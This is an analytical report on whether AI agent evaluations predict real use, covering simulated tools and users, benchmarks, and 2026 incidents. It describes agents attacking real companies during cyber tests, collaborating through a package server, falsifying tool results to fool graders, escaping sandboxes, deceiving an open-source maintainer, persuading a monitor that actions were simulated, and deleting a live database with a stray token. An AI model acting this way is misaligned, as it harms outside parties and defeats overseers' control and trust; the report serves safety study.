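Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on outside systems. If the shop's old agent looked up order 4417 and the new one decides to cancel it, the record contains no reply to the cancellation. Letting the new model act on the live system would risk the harm the test is meant to predict. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness, avoids this problem by replaying agents' sessions without working tools. The model can see the earlier tool calls in the history but can't make new ones, because the users' computers are not available. Such a replay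 can show whether a model thinks it is being tested, but not what it would do next with working tools.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate an agent's tools, and tested it on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator could consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past tool results and read from network services without changing them. Another model, the judge, then tried to tell the real ending of a session from the simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids. With all of them available to the simulator, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

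This is far more convincing than any of the simulated coding audits described earlier, but the task was easier because only the ending was simulated. The researchers had also tuned the imitator against the model that judged it. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 but doesn't compare them with the model's behaviour after release, which would be the real test of the method for agents.

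Even a more accurate imitation cannot include situations that have not yet occurred. If the shop lets its agent issue refunds for the first time, its old records contain no refund decisions to replay. The same is true of new tools, new kinds of customer and any ability that leads people to trust an agent with more important work. An imitated tool also cannot reproduce the full consequences of an action, such as how a customer or another company's agent reacts to a wrong refund.

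### What outsiders can check

Only developers have recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not good enough to decide whether a model is safe to release. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

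Public records of agents at work are also starting to appear. *TraceDance* (2026) describes an automated system that builds behaviour benchmarks from them. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitors in around 2% of them and of misrepresenting success in another 2% or so. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

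These rates are hard to compare with those from ChatGPT, where GPT-5.4 claimed to have finished work it hadn't in about 0.26% of replies, because a coding session can contain hundreds of steps and the two studies define misbehaviour differently. The 2% figures are more useful as a target for tests of coding agents. A test meant to represent ordinary work should produce roughly these rates when it uses the same models and definitions.

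### Simulated users and real people

Many agent tests also need a user for the agent to talk to, and a language model usually plays that role. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a simulated user changes the result, with retail tasks from tau-bench and GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

Changing only the simulated customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports a larger effect with a newer agent, GPT-5.5, whose average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. In 24.4% of the runs that the agent passed, the simulated user failed the benchmark's separate check on its conduct. The task score doesn't reveal these failures. On one set of tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with each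 of two simulated users, although one of them did much worse on the conduct check.

Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. To measure the mismatch, they took the difference between the two success rates at each level and averaged the differences:

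calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulated usersᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of the human runs at difficulty level i. For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 points. The overall success rates were much closer because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people and 50% of the time with simulated customers, though the 50% follows from the choice of tasks. On the hardest tasks, the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderate tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers but 39.0% with people.

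Chance probably explains part of the first gap. A task that the agent normally completes 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row, and would then count as one of the hardest. More simulated runs would also have made some of these tasks look easier. Chance is a poor explanation for the second gap, because the success rate on the moderate tasks would probably rise with more simulated runs, towards the agent's average of about 68% on all retail tasks. But there were only three tasks at each difficulty level, so a few unusual tasks could have a large effect on the results.

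The mismatch also varied between groups of participants. Among Americans, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that relied on simulated customers would miss how much worse its agent served some real customers.

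The simulated customers also used polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, twice as often as people did, and asked about twice as many questions. Their conversations failed for different reasons too. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. Real customers more often misunderstood the task or left something out. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares people with simulated users on 165 tau-bench tasks, including airline bookings, and also reports that the two behave differently. Tau-bench's scoring flaws affect both studies, but they affect runs with people and with simulated users alike.

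Although none of these experiments measured misaligned behaviour, they matter for safety because many safety tests also rely on a simulated person, such as the manager who pressed Voroshilov's email agent for bigger numbers. A simulated manager who is clearer or more patient than a real one would change how often an agent has a reason to exceed its instructions. Real people's vague requests may also leave agents more room to do things nobody authorised. The size and direction of the error in a safety test are unknown, and the retail results give no reason to assume the error is the same for easy and hard cases.

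### What tests of ability add

There is more evidence on whether test scores predict how well agents do real work. It bears only indirectly on safety, since an agent can be competent and badly behaved, or the reverse. But if ability scores, which are easier to check, don't carry over to new settings, there is at least as much reason to doubt safety scores.

Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, describe a contest led by IBM in which agents maintained industrial equipment such as chillers. Teams improved their agents on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the best entries on 11 hidden ones involving unfamiliar equipment. On the planning track, where teams changed how the agent planned its work, public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69, though the average score fell by 11.3 points.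 On the execution track, where they changed how it carried out a plan, the correlation was −0.13. (A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.)

Although 149 teams registered, the correlation of −0.13 between public and hidden execution scores comes from only 13 entries. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, which is too wide a range to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public scores don't predict hidden performance. Each scenario was also worth about 9 points, so the public leader's fall from 72.73 to 45.45 amounts to three scenarios. The result is better evidence that 11 scenarios are too few to rank agents than that results from tidy tests never transfer. The hidden scenarios were also a test rather than real maintenance work.

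The research group Epoch AI came closer to real use by giving models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. Their scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results were also close, at 164 and 166 respectively (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On these averages, the index looked like a reasonable guide to how well models did Epoch's own work.

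A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were again roughly level on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found them 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks, with Astra at 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. In research work, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. There were so few tasks that a handful could account for much of the 17-point gap, and graders at one organisation may have particular tastes. Even so, models with similar benchmark scores can differ a good deal on real work.

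An overall index can hide differences between models because it averages over many kinds of task. Lee found, for example, that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark results differ from performance in real work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. Training for safety benchmarks could likewise teach a model to refuse the familiar examples and little else.

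### Is the gap between tidy and messy tasks closing?

Agents are catching up with professionals very fast on paid work with a clear brief. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

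| Best agent | Score |
|---|---|
| At launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The first figure comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index*, the next three from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and the last from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Center for AI Safety paired the newer models with a stronger harness, so not all of the rise comes from better models.

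These projects are more realistic than most benchmarks but still tidier than real jobs. Scale AI describes them as self-contained, with a clear brief, a price and a defined deliverable. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours. The agent doesn't have to work out which of two managers to obey, cope with a colleague's half-finished changes or decide what to do with a password it wasn't meant to find. Epoch's tasks require the agent to gather more context, and progress on them has been less even. Fable's average rose by 17 points between the October and November rounds, while Astra's stayed at 65%.

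No similar series shows the gap closing for safety. OpenAI's forecasts cover three successive releases, and the latest still included the 21-fold error. Simulated audits have become more realistic, but the newest models still recognise most of them as tests. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects suggests that security by incompetence is declining, so harm rates measured on 2025 agents may underestimate the rates for later agents.

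## Incidents in which agents acted outside their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real companies or people. These tests measure whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, so testers switch off the filters that would normally block such work and tell the agent to break into a target, which is meant to be an imitation. When agents attacked real systems, the tests gave evidence about misaligned behaviour as well as ability. The cases are also relevant to whether behaviour in tests carries over to real use, because the agents were acting on real systems while much of their surroundings still looked like a test.

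### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and use it to retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves it got in. OpenAI put each agent in its own sandbox, with no direct access to the internet or to other agents. Agents installed software from an internal server that held copies of public packages.

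That server undid both kinds of isolation, as OpenAI explains in its August technical report. All the agents could reach it, so one agent could leave a note there for others. It also had undiscovered security flaws that opened a route to the internet.

Many of the agents had good reason to look for help. OpenAI's tests had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to attack through the intended flaw. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the server, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

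*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for ideas on the server, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

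About 95% of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative but did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without exploiting the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have gotten a good score by submitting the calculated flags, without attacking anyone.

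Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain it. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what they did. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. The first agent dropped it, but the hacking continued. A search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

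Agents also falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently all in small experiments. They did this to fool the automated grader and seldom reasoned about deceiving people. Even so, relying on a log of tool calls means assuming that the agent can't change it, and some of these agents could.

Three people had six days to study these transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The model made mistakes, and its descriptions often adopted the agents' point of view. The overall scale of the incident is well established, but the counts of what agents intended are rougher.

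OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' traffic took the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found new routes. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents four days later, after a separate alert, when it found that they held stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

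### Anthropic's mistaken connection to the internet

Anthropic's agents were working on exercises, built by an outside partner, in which an agent attacks a fictional organisation to find a flag. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, so the agents didn't have to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

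Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan depended on a public software repository that it could really reach | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
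| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records; in one run, deleted an account |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It disabled its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's data |

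In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often treated the internet as part of a simulation. It withdrew that view in September. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concludes that the model could read the evidence correctly but interpreted it in whatever way let it continue. It calls this biased reasoning.

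The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents by cutting a transcript shortly before a harmful step, changing what the model had just read and letting it continue. In replays that began when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, it acknowledged that the target might be real about 11% of the time, and 88% of the time when the signs of a real system were stronger. It went ahead in about 45% of replays in both cases. Only telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

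Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the exercise gave it permission:

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
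| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

For this model, a sentence about permission in the original instructions might have prevented most of the harm, but its effect may have faded. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

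Replays are inherently biased because the model starts from a transcript already full of misbehaviour and may continue in the same way. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

### The UK institute's open test

AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them, in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and it wanted to know the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

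Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were part of one agent's long campaign to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

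On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. By then the agents had been active for three days, because nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself.

AISI gives several causes. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. The instructions also didn't rule out using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people, because AISI had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. But this error can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs the agent did the same things even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

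The agent's beliefs are harder to establish. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet the agent seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

AISI describes its analysis of this question as mixed so far. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed that it was in a fictional test. Anthropic's September replays cover only the company's own incidents, so they don't settle the question.

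### Did the test conditions cause the behaviour?

There is a good case that the test conditions contributed to the incidents. The testers told the agents to hack, disabled safeguards that customers' agents would have had, and in many runs set tasks that the agents couldn't complete or believed they couldn't. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as it intended.

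Small changes to these conditions also had large effects. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the internal model's run and gave it a penalty-free way to end a broken task, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. Exits also reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. After its own incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily models compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt that OpenAI's customers' agents use. The tasks were from the same benchmark, so much of this drop probably comes from fewer attempts rather than fewer opportunities. The hundredfold drop is a best case, though, and even at a hundredth of the original rate, tens of thousands of agents running at once could still produce some attacks.

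However, models behaved very differently under similar test conditions, so the conditions can't explain the difference. Anthropic used an auditing tool like Petri to build simulated versions of the incidents and ran its other models through them. One scenario was a cyber exercise that couldn't be solved within its limits. Others were ordinary programming and data tasks that an agent could finish only by getting outside its sandbox.

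| Model | Cyber exercise: runs with a severely harmful action | Ordinary coding: runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did severe harm in the cyber exercise almost seven times as often as Sonnet 5. As with other Petri-style audits, the percentages don't estimate rates in real use, and no two runs were exactly alike. But a gap this large must come mostly from differences between the models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst in both scenarios, although its figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher in the second. The models' order also differs between columns, which suggests that the columns don't measure one general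 willingness to break rules.

The difference plausibly comes from training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks with a genuine obstacle, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The other was not, and Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. On its test of biased reasoning, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, a version with more training on such tasks averages about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

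OpenAI found something similar when it reviewed the training of its research model. Training sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings for forbidden routes, and in one run the agents probed more often as training went on.

The evidence supports the view that the models already had this tendency and that the conditions triggered it. Isolation would have prevented the harm at Anthropic, but it would also have hidden the tendency from anyone who didn't read the transcripts. Stronger isolation may be hard to maintain, too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

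In the simulated cyber exercise, models behaved worse when they suspected a test, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that they behave better. In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning described something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in 76% of its severe-harm runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. Such a test could therefore overstate the harm a model would do when it knows that everything is real. The models were right that they were in a simulation, but Mythos 5 was wrong about this in the original incidents, so its readiness to excuse harm as fictional is dangerous whether or not it sincerely believed the excuse.

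### Reproducing the incident with public models

Earlier tests might have found the tendency if it was there before July. In September, Slocum, Palan and colleagues investigated this in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) by dividing the OpenAI incident into four behaviours and trying to produce each in publicly available models. They built simple copies of the original setting and ran each model 64 times per behaviour.

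| Behaviour | How readily it appeared |
|---|---|
| Writing files to a shared server without permission | Common, according to the researchers |
| Asking other agents for help | Rare in all the models tested |
| Sharing solutions and ways around security | Varied greatly between models |
| Using what others had shared to reach outside systems | Very common |

The model GLM 5.2 tried to misuse the package server to reach the internet in all 64 runs of the first task, and left files on the server in seven. It expressed doubts about hacking in only two runs, but in 47 it expressed concern that inventing the missing data would be dishonest. Its successor, GLM 5.3, reasoned about other agents in 92% of runs on the sharing task, compared with 2% for GLM 5.2, and often went on to share a method of attack.

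Requests for help became much more common when the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate. OpenAI's research model had actually been trained to do so, which may be why its agents asked for help so readily. The copy also differed from the original in ways that could raise or lower the rates. It offered fewer things to try, a program played the other agents, and the researchers had to guess what notes those agents would have left.

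In a test of whether models would seek accomplices, which they rarely do, some models broke into the sandbox service, read the scoring code and asked for help because they concluded that it would improve their score. The researchers excluded these runs. If they hadn't read the transcripts, they would have recorded these attempts to game the test as genuine attempts to find accomplices.

Slocum and colleagues then gave an automated auditor, based on Petri, only a general description of each behaviour. It produced all four, but needed far more attempts for the request for help. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance c of at least one success is

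N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If each independent attempt has probability p of succeeding, an 80% chance of at least one success takes 16 attempts when p is 10% and 161 when p is 1%. An auditor that learned from its earlier attempts cut the computing needed for an 80% chance by a factor of 2.2.

Rare behaviour matters here because the incident needed only one agent to start the exchange of messages. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would do so. A test of 64 runs has about a 6% chance of showing this at least once, but it is almost certain to happen among 10,000 agents working at the same time. Common behaviours, such as joining an attack that others have begun, can then produce the rest of the incident. Testing agents one at a time could measure the rate of each behaviour accurately without showing that the behaviours can combine in this way.

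Slocum and colleagues claim that standard alignment tests don't measure most of the four behaviours, but they don't survey existing tests to support this. The claim is probably too broad if it includes forbidden shortcuts in general, since *ImpossibleBench* studied cheating on impossible tasks in 2025. The claim is more convincing for agents that improvise a way to communicate. Anthropic's account of its own testing supports the wider point, because its pre-release audits had found milder recklessness and biased reasoning but had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave some signs of being simulated and others of being real.

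When Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight Claude models carried out the whole attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. Hacking was far more common in Slocum and colleagues' last task, but the instructions differed. Their task files mentioned that reference solutions were on Hugging Face, while Anthropic told its models that attacking through an unrelated flaw would not count.

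### What cyber tests can say about ordinary use

Anthropic considers these behaviours unlikely when an agent hasn't been told to attack anything, and most customers don't give that instruction. AISI has no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Deployed agents have safeguards that were switched off in these tests. Anthropic ran the transcripts of its first three incidents through the filters it uses with Claude Fable 5, and the filters would have blocked all three incidents. A separate check in Claude Code, which reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, would have stopped two.

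The same tendency can also mislead a third safeguard, the monitoring model Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning helped in the internal research model's incident, which the monitor would probably have missed if the agent hadn't noticed and described the harm. An overseer may therefore need to judge an agent's actions both with and without its explanation.

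Agents also behaved this way outside hacking exercises. The agents in Anthropic's sandbox test were doing ordinary software work, and six of the eight models tried to get out in more than a quarter of runs. At OpenAI, an agent first left a message for other agents in May, during a training task that needed a missing protein file. Four days earlier, an agent completing a spreadsheet had tried to attack the package server because it couldn't open the linked documents.

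Missing files, broken links and vague permissions are common in real offices, so a company can reasonably use these incidents to decide what to check before it gives an agent wide access. But it can't estimate from them how often its agent will misbehave, because the rates come from tasks that testers made unusually hard or broke by accident. None of the three organisations measured how often agents in ordinary work face a task they can't finish while also having access that nobody meant them to have.

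## Reports of damage by agents in ordinary use

The July 2026 incidents began in cybersecurity tests. Companies and individual users also report damage by agents doing ordinary work, where nobody had told the agent to attack anything. These reports describe the stray credentials and badly placed backups that curated tests leave out. But most are a single injured party's account, and few include a full log.

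### How one request deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder published his account the next day, in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch.
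2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It looked for an access token, which software uses in place of a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API one request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier.
5. The volume held the live database. Its backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it.

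The deletion took nine seconds. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data, as Leib reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026).

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the request and the stray token but disagrees about whether tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token, so each one was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment existed, and that this one had the widest scope because Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where the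 holder can act but not what the holder can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

Crane believed the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere.

One request was enough to cause the loss because the agent could access the token, the token covered the whole account, the API deleted data immediately, and deleting the data also deleted the backups. Changing any one of these conditions would have prevented the loss or made it easier to reverse.

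### Whether a page built for people would have helped

According to Abdelwahab, a person who deletes a volume in Railway's dashboard has to confirm the deletion and then has 48 hours to change their mind. Railway's API offered neither protection, because programs that deploy software automatically had always relied on it to carry out commands immediately.

The confirmation might have helped if it had shown the agent that the volume belonged to the live system. But an agent that controls a browser can also click "confirm". The 48-hour delay is the stronger protection because it works regardless of who made the request or what they believed about the volume.

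Railway also had a safer, agent-friendly interface, an MCP server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because the PocketOS agent could bypass the server using a command line and a working token.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied "We have evals for this" when Crane contacted him, but didn't specify which tests he meant. The tests that Abdelwahab describes cover Railway's own assistant, which holds destructive changes for a person to review. Even if those tests are accurate, they may not show anything about how another company's agent behaves when it has a token and a command line.

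The case combines misaligned action with a probable mistake. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and taking a token from an unrelated file to do so would have been unauthorised even if the volume had held only test data. The agent seems to have destroyed the live database because it was mistaken about which system the volume belonged to.

### Three more reports of lost data

In July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) retells the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in Prisma, a popular tool for managing databases. The command uses a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma wipes and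 then rebuilds from the project's past changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped the live database.

Prisma reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews. The agent then stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources.

This was most likely a mistake. The agent had permission to work on the database, and the account contains no evidence that it knew what the command would do. The interface also made the danger easy to miss, since "diff" normally means a harmless comparison. A monitor that searched for words like "drop" or "delete" would probably have let the command through, and a label for destructive tools would have helped only if someone had applied it here.

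The September report offers much less evidence. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. That speed, about 468 files a second, suggests that the agent ran a few commands that each deleted whole folders. The developer has deleted the original Reddit post, so readers can't check what the agent's instructions were or why it ran those commands.

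In October, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. Its anonymous sources claimed that the production company had given the agent access to the server (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. Its programme director then blamed human error and a failed backup, and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. That denial doesn't quite rule out AI involvement, as Landymore (2026) points out in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. But the programme director, a named source, contradicts the anonymous ones, so the deletion shouldn't count as an agent incident without better evidence.

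### Instructions lost when the context is shortened

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long run approaches the limit, many harnesses replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, that instruction is no longer in the model's context.

In early 2026, Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, told her assistant, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw, only to suggest which emails to delete. After a compaction of its context dropped that instruction, the agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to the summary in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The deletions are closer to a fault in the harness than to misaligned behaviour, because the agent no longer had the rule it broke. Li and colleagues, who cite Yue's report, also mention resistance to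 shutdown. If an agent ignored a new order to stop, a forgotten instruction would not explain it.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether agents overstep the limits on their work when a summary of their history omits those limits. Agents given the full history, or a summary that kept the limits, never overstepped them. Agents given a summary without the limits overstepped them in 87% of cases. The study omitted the limits on purpose, so it shows the effect of losing them but doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

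Other studies suggest that agents often lose instructions during compaction, when earlier context is replaced with a summary. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that told it to keep safety rules when summarising. After one compaction, 53% of the rules survived, and after five, 10% did. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

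Ordinary benchmarks can miss this completely, because an agent can still build the right program after forgetting which files it must not touch. In the same paper, forcing models with very large contexts to compact earlier barely changed their task scores.

A fairly simple remedy is to extract users' constraints separately and pin them in the context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which this preserved most of the constraints, while compaction alone kept only 17% on average. Another option is to replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the instructions untouched. In a coding benchmark, agents solved as many tasks this way as they did with summarising, at lower cost.

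### Why an apology is weak evidence of motive

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. In a reply that Crane presents as a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given.

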